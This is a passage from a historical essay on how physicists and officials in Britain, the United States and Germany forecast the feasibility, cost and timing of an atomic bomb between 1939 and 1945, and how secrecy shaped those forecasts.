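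In June Siegfried Flügge, a physicist at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry in Berlin, discussed the same possibility in the journal *Die Naturwissenschaften*. His article, "Can nuclear energy be utilized for practical purposes?", reviewed the worldwide research. He calculated that a large enough mass of uranium would release its energy in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, in "an exceedingly violent explosion". The article confirmed the fear of physicists in Britain, France and America that Germans were thinking about this.

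### How the publication pact failed

Szilard had been trying to prevent this kind of openness since February. His campaign began when a secretary at Columbia opened a telegram from Halban by mistake, and Szilard learned that it described Joliot's experiments as secret. He mistakenly concluded that Joliot was looking for neutrons from fission. Joliot had barely started on fission at the time, and Weart could not establish what the telegram was about, but Joliot was soon looking for those neutrons.

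On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that fission might release neutrons, that a chain reaction might then lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that physicists might have to stop publishing. He promised to cable if anyone agreed on such a step. Two days later Joliot got a letter from Fermi, who said that he was working on fission too and did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot, Halban and Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and on 18 March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

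The Columbia physicists had reached the same result independently. They estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. On 15 March, as they finished their papers, German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. The physicists sent the papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Three days later Szilard and Teller tried to persuade Fermi to keep the results secret. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to go along with the majority, and he asked the journal to hold the papers back.

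Then news of the French article arrived. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, the figure that mattered for a chain reaction. They left the decision to Pegram, who took his time.

Meanwhile Szilard and his friends tried to get other physicists to join them. On 31 March Weisskopf cabled Halban with a plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish their claim to a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Blackett and Cockcroft promised support from Britain. The editor of the *Physical Review* and the fission group at the Carnegie Institution agreed to cooperate. Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, or that anyone could keep important results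 from military experts, but he went along with the plan too.

Joliot's group answered around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had seen a 24 February report from an American news service that Richard Roberts at the Carnegie Institution had found neutrons from uranium. Szilard cabled back that Roberts had found something else. Roberts's neutrons came out seconds after fission, in numbers too small to sustain a chain reaction. In his last cable, Joliot advised publishing now. On 7 April his group sent *Nature* its estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission.

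The French had better reasons for refusing than the mistaken news report. Joliot believed in open science, and the group needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart suggests that they might have found the proposal more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written. Szilard had won over most of the people he needed, but neither the French nor Pegram knew how far he had got. Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the American papers appeared on 15 April.

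The French paper followed on 22 April and gave 3.5 neutrons per fission, give or take 0.7. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate that convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility was about 40 percent too high. Europeans seem to have read *Nature* before the American papers reached them, and they reacted within days:

- On 24 April Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, physical chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive.
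- In Göttingen Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk on a "uranium burner" for producing energy, and his superior, Georg Joos, wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education. The ministry arranged a conference for 29 April, which decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. By the summer the army had its own nuclear research office as well.
- In Britain G. P. Thomson alerted the government. On 26 April the Minister for the Co-ordination of Defence asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain all the uranium they could from Belgium.

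Several powers started nuclear programmes after Joliot's publication. MIRI's summary of Grace's study attributes the programmes to the publication, but overstates their purpose by calling them weapons programmes. Joos and Hanle were proposing a source of energy, and the British scientists gave nuclear power an even chance of working and considered an explosive far less likely. By August, Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist, had persuaded Winston Churchill to advise the Air Secretary that there was no need to fear a bomb for the time being.

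The pact would probably have delayed German work, though a delay of months seems more likely than one of years. Joliot and Bohr had both argued that secrecy would not keep Germany from learning what mattered, but Harteck, Groth and Joos wrote their letters only after reading a published measurement of how many neutrons fission released. Few laboratories could have made that measurement, since it took ingenuity and a powerful radioactive source. Even so, German physicists already knew that fission released neutrons, and counting them was the obvious next step.

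### Why a bomb still seemed remote

Most physicists who took the idea of a bomb seriously didn't expect one soon. According to Badash and colleagues, most nuclear physicists thought that if anyone made a weapon, it would be the next generation. Some acted accordingly. Fermi, for example, spent the summer of 1939 studying cosmic rays in Michigan, while Szilard wrote to him about a large experiment with uranium and graphite.

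They had technical reasons for this. Nobody had yet proved that a chain reaction was possible. Isolating enough uranium-235 looked hopeless, and they doubted that anyone could bring the material together fast enough for it to explode. Some Europeans still believed there would be no war, and many Americans thought their country would stay out of one, so a weapon that was years away didn't seem urgent. Those who did work on fission often expected to show that a bomb could not be built, but they wanted to be sure in case Hitler's scientists found otherwise.

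Badash and colleagues also blame scientists' habit of saying no more than their data support. The habit is useful in writing papers, but in forecasting it easily turns "nobody has shown how" into "nobody will". Part of their evidence for what people thought in 1939 comes from questionnaires that 37 scientists returned in 1983, more than forty years later. Letters and notebooks from 1939 are more reliable, and they show more excitement about bombs than the questionnaires do.

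Money probably mattered more than habit. Between 1935 and 1939 neither the US Army nor the Navy spent more than seven million dollars a year on research. In October 1939 Szilard asked the Union Carbide and Carbon Company to lend him $2,000 worth of graphite, and it refused. The bomb eventually cost about two billion dollars. A physicist who judged a separation plant by the budgets he knew was right to call it impossible, and he had no particular reason to imagine that a government would pay for it. Bohr did imagine a whole country working on the bomb, but he meant this as a reason nobody would try.

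The physicists had also left out half of the cost calculation, which was how little uranium-235 might be enough. Bohr and Furry did discuss pure uranium-235 in April, which makes Weart's account of what physicists had considered a little too strong, but they didn't estimate the amount needed. In June Peierls, then at Birmingham, wrote a paper on how to calculate the critical size of a mass of uranium. He hesitated to publish it because of what it might lead to, but went ahead once he was convinced that ordinary uranium was very unlikely to sustain a chain reaction and that nobody was likely to separate enough uranium-235. He didn't work out the critical size for uranium-235 until early 1940, with Frisch.

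## Britain and the United States judge the same evidence, 1940–1942

In early 1940, physicists in Britain and the United States were reading the same papers on fission. By July 1941 a British committee had concluded that a bomb was practicable and that the material for it could be ready by the end of 1943. The corresponding American committee was still working mainly on reactors, although the United States was richer and had at least as many good physicists. Little of the relevant evidence was secret at the start, so secrecy can't fully explain the difference.

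### The question others had skipped

British officials were sceptical at first. Lindemann had assured Churchill in August 1939 that he need not fear an atomic bomb for the time being. The historian Sabine Lee reports in *Crucial?* (2022) that Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's scientific committee on air defence, told the War Cabinet that the probability of "anything of real military significance" was very low. Both men were right about natural uranium, and hardly anyone expected to have large amounts of anything else.

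Frisch and Peierls were at Birmingham, where many of the physicists were working on radar. The two refugees were officially enemy aliens and could not join that secret work, so they had time to think about uranium. Peierls was also fairly new to nuclear physics. He had started out in the theory of solids and did not complete the move until about 1938, according to Shifman's *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020).

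Early in 1940 Frisch and Peierls asked how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. The physicists who discussed the isotope in 1939 had not estimated the amount, and Peierls had not yet applied his own method to it. They gave their answer in a secret memorandum in March. In the technical half, reproduced by the bookseller John Ptak (2008), they accepted that ordinary uranium would not explode, but pointed out that earlier discussions seemed to have "overlooked" the possibility of using the separated isotope. They put its critical mass at about 600 grams, compared with Perrin's figure of 40 tonnes for natural uranium oxide, and suggested a kilogram as a suitable size for a bomb.

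Nobody had measured how uranium-235 responds to fast neutrons, so Frisch and Peierls argued from theory that almost every collision would cause fission. This was too optimistic. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium, of which about 51 were uranium-235, and Ord puts the critical mass for its design at somewhat less than half of that, which makes the 1940 estimate too low by a factor of tens. Frisch and Peierls also thought that thermal diffusion was simple enough to separate the isotope on a fairly large scale, but it worked only for the first stage of enrichment. Accurate figures would have led to the same conclusion about the physics, but officials might have found the memorandum easier to put aside.

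In the other half of *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, written for readers who weren't physicists, Frisch and Peierls (1940) predicted an explosion equal to about 1,000 tons of dynamite, which would probably destroy the centre of a big city. They also predicted radiation that would go on killing people for days. The Hiroshima explosion was about eight times as powerful, allowing for the fact that a ton of dynamite releases about 60 percent more energy than a ton of TNT, but they were right about what such a bomb would do to a city.

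Frisch and Peierls had no secret information. They used Bohr's published theory and the published counts of neutrons released in fission, so physicists at Columbia or Berkeley could have made the same calculation in the same month.

### The MAUD committee's forecasts

Mark Oliphant, the Australian head of physics at Birmingham, sent the memorandum to Tizard, and it went on to G. P. Thomson. A new committee under Thomson, later codenamed MAUD, first met on 10 April 1940. Its members included Chadwick, Cockcroft, Blackett and Oliphant. Frisch and Peierls could not join because they were enemy aliens. Graham Farmelo, who wrote a book about Churchill and the bomb, said in a lecture on the subject that the two men even received a note asking them to keep their own idea secret.

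The members began, as they later wrote, "with more skepticism than belief", but a year of experiments at several universities changed their minds. By the spring of 1941 Chadwick thought a bomb was "not only possible – it was inevitable", as his biographer Andrew Brown quotes him in *The blast from an Atomic Bomb*. He asked Geoffrey Taylor, a Cambridge physicist outside the committee and the leading expert on explosions, how much damage it would do. Taylor replied on 10 May that a bomb with 10 kilograms of uranium would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of TNT, but produce a blast comparable to that of only 300 to 500 tons, because the rest of the energy would stay behind as very hot air.

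In its July report, the MAUD Committee (1941) forecast that a bomb containing 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant costing about £5 million ($20 million) would produce a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, enough for three bombs a month. Imperial Chemical Industries, Britain's largest chemical company, thought a plant could supply enough for one bomb by the end of 1943 if no major difficulty of "an entirely unforeseen character" arose.

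The physics in these forecasts was good. By Ord's reading, the committee expected a bomb to release the energy of about 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 13,000 tons, but it contained nearly five times as much uranium-235 as the committee had planned on. Per kilogram of uranium-235, the committee forecast about 320 tons and the bomb released about 250. The members admitted that nobody could test the principle on a small scale and that they were unsure of the critical size, but they correctly thought it most unlikely that their error was large enough to change the conclusion.

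The British were much too optimistic about the plant. Ord calculates that the American plants for separating uranium-235 cost more than 40 times the British estimate. The comparison seems fair, because by the end of the war those plants were producing a little under a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, enough for one bomb every two months. (Ord describes the British plant as making ten bombs a year, but the committee wrote three a month.) Part of the excess arose because the United States built several kinds of plant at once in case some failed. But even the gaseous diffusion plant, the type the British had recommended, cost about 20 times their estimate to build, as Ord's figures imply.

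The errors in material and plant cost compounded each other. The committee expected plant costing $20 million to produce three bombs a month, but the Americans spent at least $870 million on plants that produced half a bomb a month. For each bomb per month of capacity, the plant cost about 260 times the forecast. Ord finds that the committee's forecast of operating cost per bomb was also too low, by a factor of about 70.

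Physicists could estimate the critical mass from theory and small experiments, but nobody had ever built anything like the separation plant. The committee recognised that it had gone nearly as far as it could in the laboratory and needed to build a 20-stage model before spending heavily, but it still thought the process did not look "unduly difficult as a piece of chemical engineering". A lack of contact between disciplines doesn't explain the mistake, because the members had consulted industrial engineers, who had no comparable plant to learn from either.

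The committee forecast how long the work would take better than it forecast the date. The bomb came about a year and a half after the committee's date of the end of 1943, but the committee had assumed that work would start at once and at high priority. It allowed nearly two and a half years, and the Americans took just under three after beginning a full effort in September 1942. Its estimate was nearly right, but for a project that spent far more than it had forecast.

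The MAUD Committee underestimated the military value of heavy water. It knew that Germany was trying to secure supplies, but thought heavy water was useful only for processes "not likely to be of immediate war value". It meant reactors, but a heavy-water reactor can make plutonium, the material used in the Nagasaki bomb.

### Whether Britain could build it

By August 1941 Lindemann had become an "atomic convert", in the words of the Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Nuclear Weapons*. On 27 August he sent Churchill, by then prime minister, a summary of the committee's findings. He wanted Britain to build its own plant, since whoever owned one "should be able to dictate terms to the rest of the world". Churchill replied that he was content with existing explosives but that "we must not stand in the path of improvement". By September the chiefs of staff had agreed. Andrew Brown notes in *Historic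 Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that this made Britain the first country to decide to build an atomic bomb.

Blackett accepted that a bomb was possible but thought the plan was absurd, and he circulated memoranda arguing that wartime Britain could not make one. Farmelo judges that he was right. A year later the country had neither the steel nor the skilled workers for even a pilot separation plant. The minister in charge, John Anderson, warned Churchill that building the full plant during the war was out of the question.

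In October 1941 Roosevelt suggested to Churchill that the two countries coordinate their work on the atomic bomb or conduct it jointly. Churchill took seven weeks to reply, and did so without enthusiasm. The historian Kevin Ruane (2022) writes that most other government scientists thought Lindemann was far too optimistic about Britain's prospects on its own, but that Churchill consulted only Lindemann. When the British came to favour a joint project a year later, the Americans no longer wanted an equal partner.

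Secrecy contributed to this mistake by limiting the number of people who could object. Churchill did not even tell his deputy prime minister about the bomb. But Blackett's critical forecast was already available to the people who did know. Better access to information would not have helped Churchill, because he listened to one adviser, Lindemann, who disliked Blackett.

### A letter about a bomb too heavy to fly

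The American project began with a less useful forecast. In his letter to Roosevelt of 2 August 1939, Einstein warned of extremely powerful uranium bombs but suggested they might be too heavy for aircraft and would have to arrive by ship. Like most physicists that summer, he and Szilard were thinking of bombs made with tons of ordinary uranium. The economist Alexander Sachs brought the letter to the president in October, with supporting papers that Lee calls rather indigestible. By contrast, she thinks a politician with a lay interest in science could have followed even the technical half of the Frisch-Peierls memorandum.

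Roosevelt set up the Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Its other original members were two ordnance officers, one from the army and one from the navy. Nagamiya records that the committee's initial grant was $6,000 for uranium and graphite, which Fermi and Szilard wanted for testing whether natural uranium would sustain a chain reaction.

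The experiment was sensible and led to the first reactor, but it did not show how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. Ord writes that the American programme did not consider a fast-neutron bomb made of uranium-235 for two years, until the British explained it. This may be slightly too strong, since Szilard had written about fast neutrons in March 1939 and physicists discussed the question a year later. Still, none of this led the committee to make an estimate like the one made in Birmingham.

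The committee's low spending fit its beliefs that only a ship could carry the bomb and that the bomb's material might not explode. Such a weapon had a weaker claim to funding than aircraft and radar. Opinion among scientists was also discouraging. *Statement Of The Problem*, the second chapter of the Smyth Report, records that many of them felt instinctively in 1939 and 1940 that atomic power might never come.

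### American physicists censor their journals

Szilard was more successful in persuading physicists to keep their results secret in 1940 than in 1939. War had begun in Europe, and fewer physicists thought open publication was harmless. He persuaded Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite, which suggested it would work as a moderator. He also persuaded Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, to withhold an article proposing that a reactor could turn uranium-238 into a new material for bombs. Gregory Breit, a theorist who served on a committee of the National Research Council, then organised a wider system. Editors sent him papers on fission, other physicists reviewed them, and authors agreed to delay publishing any that looked dangerous.

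Secrecy was still voluntary, and the *Physical Review* published one of the most important papers. In 1940 Edwin McMillan's team at Berkeley had bombarded uranium with neutrons and identified element 93, neptunium. Neptunium decays into element 94, plutonium, so the paper described the first half of the route that Turner had kept quiet about. According to Ord, American and other scientists working on fission protested its publication. When the Berkeley team identified plutonium early in 1941, it kept the discovery secret.

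The neptunium paper seems to have helped other countries very little. Ord finds no sign that governments able to use it noticed it at the time. German scientists even published their own work on neptunium in 1942. A physicist who read the paper in 1940 could have worked out that element 94 might be useful in a bomb, but only by connecting a result in nuclear chemistry with the design of reactors.

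Censorship also gave Soviet physicists a clue. In 1940 they noticed that prominent Americans had stopped publishing, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. They overestimated the American effort, since the government was then spending very little, and mainly on reactors. The missing papers were good evidence that physicists thought bombs were worth keeping secret, but much weaker evidence that anyone was building one.

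Frisch and Peierls finished their memorandum in March 1940, using published results, before Breit's censorship system was in place. Censorship therefore did not stop Americans from making the same calculation, but it later made it harder for a physicist outside the American project to notice that the project had left it out.

### Three reviews in six months

In the spring of 1941 the National Academy of Sciences appointed a panel to advise on the military importance of fission. Arthur Compton, a physicist at Chicago, chaired it, and its members included Lawrence. The panel met Briggs's committee on 30 April and reported on 17 May.

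The panel considered three military uses. Aircraft might scatter radioactive material over enemy territory, though not before 1943. Reactors might power submarines and other ships about three years after the first chain reaction. Compton wrote in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that bombs could "hardly be anticipated before 1945", and the first one exploded in July of that year.

Compton's panel also put the odds of a chain reaction in natural uranium at better than even, and thought it might come within 18 months. Fermi's reactor, which used graphite as its moderator, started 18 and a half months later. The panel was less accurate about moderators. It considered graphite less promising than beryllium or heavy water, but recommended the graphite experiment anyway because the materials were available and the result would be useful.

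The May review's weakness was its treatment of the bomb itself. Compton's panel expected bomb material to split on capturing slow neutrons, and it thought uranium-235 did not need the "urgent emphasis" it gave to natural uranium. It did note that a reactor might make large amounts of element 94, plutonium, and that this might be a quicker way to a bomb. On this point the Americans were more farsighted than the MAUD committee was two months later. The panel thought plutonium bombs might be possible within a year of the first chain reaction. They took more than two and a half years, but the panel had added some years for the hazards involved, so its forecast of 1945 still proved correct.

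A second review, dated 11 July, disappointed Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research. Gosling writes that several days later Bush and his deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard, received a draft of the MAUD report from their liaison office in London. The draft did not immediately persuade them, and Brown quotes their view that it was time to examine "whether the whole business should be continued at all".

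Compton's panel, which now included chemists and engineers, reported again on 6 November. This report was entirely about a uranium-235 bomb. Progress in separating isotopes had made the question urgent (National Academy of Sciences, 1941). The panel also used a secret British calculation of how efficiently a bomb would explode, so it was no longer working from American results alone. Roosevelt had already committed funds in October, so the review supported a decision to expand the work but did not initiate it.

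| Forecast | MAUD Committee, July 1941 | National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | Outcome, mostly from Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in a bomb | 11 kg | 2–100 kg | About 51 kg, more than the design needed |
| Energy released, in TNT | About 320 tons per kg | About 300 tons per kg | About 250 tons per kg |
| Cost of separation plant | $20 million | $50–100 million | At least $870 million |
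| First bomb | Material by the end of 1943 | Three or four years at full effort | August 1945 |

The American forecasts of November 1941 were less precise than the British ones but closer to the truth on cost and time. The estimate of the plant's cost was still too low by a factor of 9 to 17. The forecast of three or four years gave a date between late 1944 and late 1945, a range that includes the actual date. The range for the amount of uranium-235 was so wide that it was almost certain to include the right value, but it reflected what the panel knew. The MAUD committee had given a single figure for this amount, which nobody had measured properly, and an official might have thought the matter was settled.

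Secrecy also clearly distorted a forecast in the November review. The panel had heard that Taylor considered a uranium explosion as destructive as TNT of the same energy, but it had not seen his calculation and could not judge it. It decided that the destructive effect would be only a tenth as great. Taylor's May letter to Chadwick had instead put the blast at 30 to 50 percent of that from TNT of equal energy. His estimate was closer than the panel's, since about half the energy of a fission bomb exploded in air goes into blast. If the panel had seen this letter, it would probably have raised its estimate at least threefold. This would not have changed its recommendation, because it thought that even the weaker bombs would be decisive.

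### The reports in Briggs's safe

The British had been sending minutes and reports to Briggs, and wondered why they heard almost nothing back. In the late summer of 1941, Oliphant flew to the United States to see him. Oliphant recalled that "this inarticulate and unimpressive man" had put the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee (quoted in Ptak). Oliphant then went to Lawrence, Conant and Fermi. Lawrence took up the case at once and argued for a much larger effort. A Soviet spy sent Moscow a summary of the British findings in September, so Soviet intelligence may have had them slightly before many of the American scientists on the project.

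The story makes Briggs look like the cause of the American delay, and Ord describes his committee as badly run. Some of the blame is fair, but the documents support a less harsh judgment than Oliphant's. The May review records that Briggs, on behalf of his committee, had urged a stronger effort. Although he kept the MAUD conclusions in his safe, Bush and Conant, the two officials with the most influence, had the draft by another route in July and still had doubts.

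Locking up the final report probably delayed the Americans by a few weeks, and locking up the earlier papers may have delayed them longer. In May 1941, fourteen months after the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, Compton's panel was still describing a bomb in terms of slow neutrons. If its members had read the British papers as they arrived, they might have asked about fast neutrons and critical mass several months sooner. The effect is hard to measure because some British information did reach the panel. It knew of Halban's heavy-water experiments in Cambridge and wanted to fly him to the United States, but those experiments were about reactors.

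Secrecy also caused trouble inside the American project, where some researchers with clearance didn't know what other cleared researchers had found. Compton's panel called it vital that researchers learn of each other's advances and discuss their problems, and wrote that "only thus can rapid progress be made". The panel probably wouldn't have recommended this if they had already been doing it.

Peacetime priorities seem to explain a good deal of the slow American start. Britain was fighting Germany when Frisch and Peierls wrote, they feared that German physicists had had the same idea, and the British committee met within weeks. The United States was neutral until December 1941, and Compton's panel still thought the next six months' results might show that vigorous work on uranium was no longer justified, given the other military demands on physicists. The panel reassured its readers that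 most of the physicists and chemists on the project were not qualified for important defence jobs elsewhere. In both countries, uranium research employed people whom more urgent projects could not or would not use, which in Birmingham had given two very able theorists time to ask a neglected question.

Neutrality cannot be the main reason for the delay in 1941, however, because the Americans changed course before Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt committed funds within about three months of the MAUD draft's arrival in Washington and soon after Oliphant's visit. Money and political will were available once somebody argued that the critical mass was small, that there was a plausible method of separation, and that a bomb could be ready before the war was likely to end.

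The make-up of the two committees probably mattered more. Thomson's consisted of working physicists who had received a specific claim about a bomb and set out to test it. Briggs's began with an administrator and two officers, who had received a vague warning and money for an experiment on natural uranium. They could have recruited someone at almost no cost to estimate how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, but none of them had a strong reason to think of it. A physicist in Briggs's place might not have thought of it either, since Bohr, Fermi and Szilard all discussed fission for a year without publishing or circulating such an estimate.

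The American delay therefore seems to have had different main causes at different times. Until the spring of 1940, the necessary facts were public, but nobody in the United States put them together. For the next year or so, British scientists had the answer, but secrecy and Briggs's handling of their papers slowed its spread. Nearly all the American spending came after September 1942, so an earlier estimate of the critical mass could have let the expensive work start as much as a year earlier. The United States would still have had to build the plants, whose cost both countries had underestimated for reasons that had little to do with secrecy.

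## Germany's judgment that a bomb would come too late

In the autumn of 1939 the German army was running a fission research programme with some of the world's best physicists, while the United States had an advisory committee with $6,000 to spend. By June 1942 the Americans were about to build factories for bomb material. That month Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, agreed to support a small reactor project after hearing that a bomb would take too long to affect the war. The forecast was correct, but some of the reasoning behind it was poor, and the physicists who made it were astonished three years later when an American bomb destroyed Hiroshima.

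### The uranium club

The army did not answer the letter that Harteck and Groth sent in April 1939 until 22 August, when it replied favourably, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Kant, 2002). When war began in September, the army's weapons office, Army Ordnance, pushed aside a civilian research council that had formed its own working group. It called up physicists for a new group, which they nicknamed the uranium club. Asked about his motives in a 1967 interview, Harteck said that German scientists got no support for pure science and that the War Office had the money.

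The club never had many more than 70 to 100 scientists, who worked in separate groups at universities and institutes. Several of its leaders disliked each other. Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate at Leipzig and the club's leading theorist, was on poor terms with Harteck, with the experimenter Walther Bothe, and with Kurt Diebner, the army physicist who ran the club.

Heisenberg sent the army his first forecast in December 1939. He wrote that enriching uranium-235 was the surest way to build a reactor and the only way to make an explosive several powers of ten stronger than any existing one. Ordinary uranium could also run a reactor, with heavy water or very pure carbon as the moderator. This was a good feasibility forecast, made three months before the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, but Heisenberg didn't say how much uranium-235 an explosive would need. According to *How Realistic Was the Threat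 of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), his treatment of the explosive filled half a page of a 42-page report and really described an exploding reactor.

In July 1940 Heisenberg's close colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that a reactor could produce a new explosive, element 93. That element decays too quickly to be useful, but it decays into plutonium, element 94. Popp and colleagues write that McMillan's neptunium paper corrected Weizsäcker's mistake. An army review of February 1942 cites Weizsäcker's recollection of the paper, so German physicists had certainly noticed it by then, and Ord seems to be mistaken in thinking that it went unnoticed in every country able to use it. But the German physicists made little use of it. The review's introduction and conclusion described element 94 as promising, but its technical chapters, which drew on 140 secret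 reports, contained no work on that element.

### Too late for this war

While Germany was winning, its leaders saw little need for a new kind of weapon. In December 1941 the Soviet army drove the Germans back from Moscow and the United States entered the war. Army Ordnance then declared that it could justify uranium research only if an application was certain "in the foreseeable future". Its review two months later proposed three lines of future work: developing a reactor into a usable machine, adapting it to drive ships, and making an explosive from uranium or element 94. The reviewers thought nobody could yet reliably assess the prospects of an explosive. The army handed the project back to the civilian research council.

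German officials received estimates of a bomb's size and of the time needed to build one. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project (1939–1945) Myths and Facts*, reports that an anonymous paper for Army Ordnance in the spring of 1942, probably based on Heisenberg's work, put the critical mass at 10 to 100 kilograms. When Heisenberg met Speer and senior officers in Berlin on 4 June, Field Marshal Erhard Milch asked him how big a bomb would have to be to destroy a city like London. Heisenberg reportedly answered that it would be about the size of a pineapple. The introduction to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* states that the scientists told Speer they could not build a bomb in less than three to five years with the resources they had.

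These estimates are close to the National Academy of Sciences' figures of seven months earlier, which were 2 to 100 kilograms and three or four years. Yet Roosevelt approved production of the bomb, while Speer settled for a reactor. The United States had a huge undamaged economy and could accept a three-year wait, but Germany needed tanks and ammunition at once.

The German physicists also asked for little. Popp and colleagues cite an estimate that the whole wartime nuclear programme cost about 10 million marks, against 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. After the war Heisenberg said that he and his colleagues wouldn't have had "the moral courage" to recommend in the spring of 1942 that the government employ 120,000 men on the project. His former pupil Erich Bagge said that if Germany had spent 10 billion marks and failed, all the physicists would have lost their heads. Both men were explaining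 their own conduct after the war, but the incentive they described was real. A physicist who promised a bomb and failed risked far more than one who said it would take too long, so the advice that reached Speer probably leaned towards longer estimates.

### Bothe's graphite

The club's immediate aim was a reactor, and its choice of moderator later became the most famous technical mistake of the German project. Carbon would work only if its nuclei absorbed few neutrons. Heisenberg had estimated from theory that carbon's absorption was 3 millibarns. In April 1940 Karl-Heinz Höcker, a theorist in Weizsäcker's group, calculated that a carbon reactor would fail at 7.8 or above. In January 1941 Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested graphite from Siemens, probably the purest carbon made in quantity in Germany. After correcting for the impurities they could find, they got 7.5 millibarns, give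 or take 1. They concluded that carbon would hardly work without enriched uranium.

Many later writers treated this measurement as the error that kept Germany from building a reactor. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, states that it led the Germans to drop all work on graphite as a moderator. Ord writes that they never discovered the mistake. Heisenberg blamed Bothe for leaving air between the graphite blocks.

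The secret German reports support a different account, in which the problem was boron in the graphite. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, simulated the experiment and found that air gaps had made no noticeable difference. Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million matter. Bothe had burned a sample of the graphite and tested the ash for impurities, but much of the boron had escaped during the burning, in a way that scientists didn't fully understand until the 1950s. He therefore attributed the boron's absorption to the carbon. He also used an inaccurate figure from Heisenberg for how carbon scatters neutrons, and Fermi's team used nearly the same one.

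In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle, whose talk had prompted Joos's letter to the ministry two years earlier, reported that the Siemens graphite contained boron, possibly enough to explain the whole discrepancy. He also suggested that some of the boron had escaped as vapour when Bothe burned the sample. Army Ordnance sent reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's findings directly.

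The army found out about the error despite compartmentalization. Its reviewers noted the boron in February 1942 and accepted that carbon itself probably absorbed less than Bothe had measured. They rejected graphite anyway, because they thought it practically impossible to make carbon any purer. Bothe had still been right about the graphite he could get. Using modern values, Park and colleagues put the absorption of the Siemens graphite, boron included, at 7.7 millibarns, against 4.1 for the graphite that National Carbon, an American manufacturer, made for Fermi's first reactor.

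### What Fermi's unpublished result would have changed

Fermi had measured carbon's absorption at 3.0 millibarns in April 1940, but Szilard persuaded him not to publish the result. It matched Heisenberg's theoretical estimate, so if German physicists had seen it, they would have had good reason to doubt Bothe's much higher figure and look harder for impurities.

They would also have been relying on a figure that Fermi reached by luck. Park and colleagues think he got such a low value from ordinary commercial graphite only because of errors in his method, and when his team repeated the measurement in 1942 it got 4.9. In January 1941, within two weeks of Bothe's experiment, Fermi tested graphite ash and was puzzled to find less than half the absorption he expected. Szilard guessed that boron had escaped when the graphite was burned, and Hanle made the same guess three months later. But a physicist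 at National Carbon told Szilard that any such loss would be small.

The Americans solved their problem by finding better raw material. In the winter of 1941–42 they learned that a company in Pennsylvania was making graphite from an exceptionally pure petroleum coke, a solid left over from oil refining. Siemens had made its best graphite from American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940. It then turned to cokes made from coal, which German steelworks also needed badly. Publishing Fermi's result would not have given Germany the raw material.

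In 1947, a former Siemens manager wrote to Heisenberg that the company could have made purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time, and that he was surprised nobody had asked. Heisenberg replied that this was probably true, but that the authorities would have had to take more interest. Park and colleagues take the manager to mean a small quantity, whereas Fermi's reactor used about 350 tons. Even a small quantity would have let Bothe measure carbon's neutron absorption more accurately. The physicists and the manufacturer seem not to have discussed the problem, and secrecy may have been one reason.

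Heavy water had advantages of its own. A heavy-water reactor needed much less uranium, and the navy was interested because the reactor's smaller size would have suited submarines. The world's only large source of heavy water was a plant in Norway. Germany occupied Norway in 1940 and didn't pay for the plant's deliveries. Popp and colleagues think this strongly influenced the army. They date the army's choice of heavy water to May 1940, but they also say it was based on a measurement Bothe made eight months later. If the date is right, the measurement only confirmed a decision the army had already made.

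Heavy water was in short supply. The Norwegian plant at first produced only 10 kilograms a month. Heisenberg's last experiment, in the spring of 1945, used about 1.4 tonnes of heavy water, while the first American heavy-water reactor had used 6.3 tonnes. Harteck complained after the war that officials had kept arguing over production methods because nobody would spend 10 million marks on something that might cost 3 million.

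Withholding Fermi's result therefore probably kept Germany from learning more about carbon, but not from building a reactor. The Germans seem to have made no use of the Soviet paper on graphite either.

### What the microphones recorded

From July 1945 to January 1946 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. The record is incomplete because the British translated only the passages that interested them and then reused the discs, but it is still the best evidence of what the Germans believed before they had time to agree on a story.

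Before dinner on 6 August a British officer told Hahn that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb. Hahn told the others, and most of them refused to believe it. Heisenberg said he did not believe "a word of the whole thing" and suggested that some American amateur was bluffing. Weizsäcker doubted that the bomb had anything to do with uranium. Hahn had thought a bomb would not be possible for another twenty years, but Diebner said that they had always thought one bomb would take two years. At nine o'clock they heard the official announcement and realised that the news was true.

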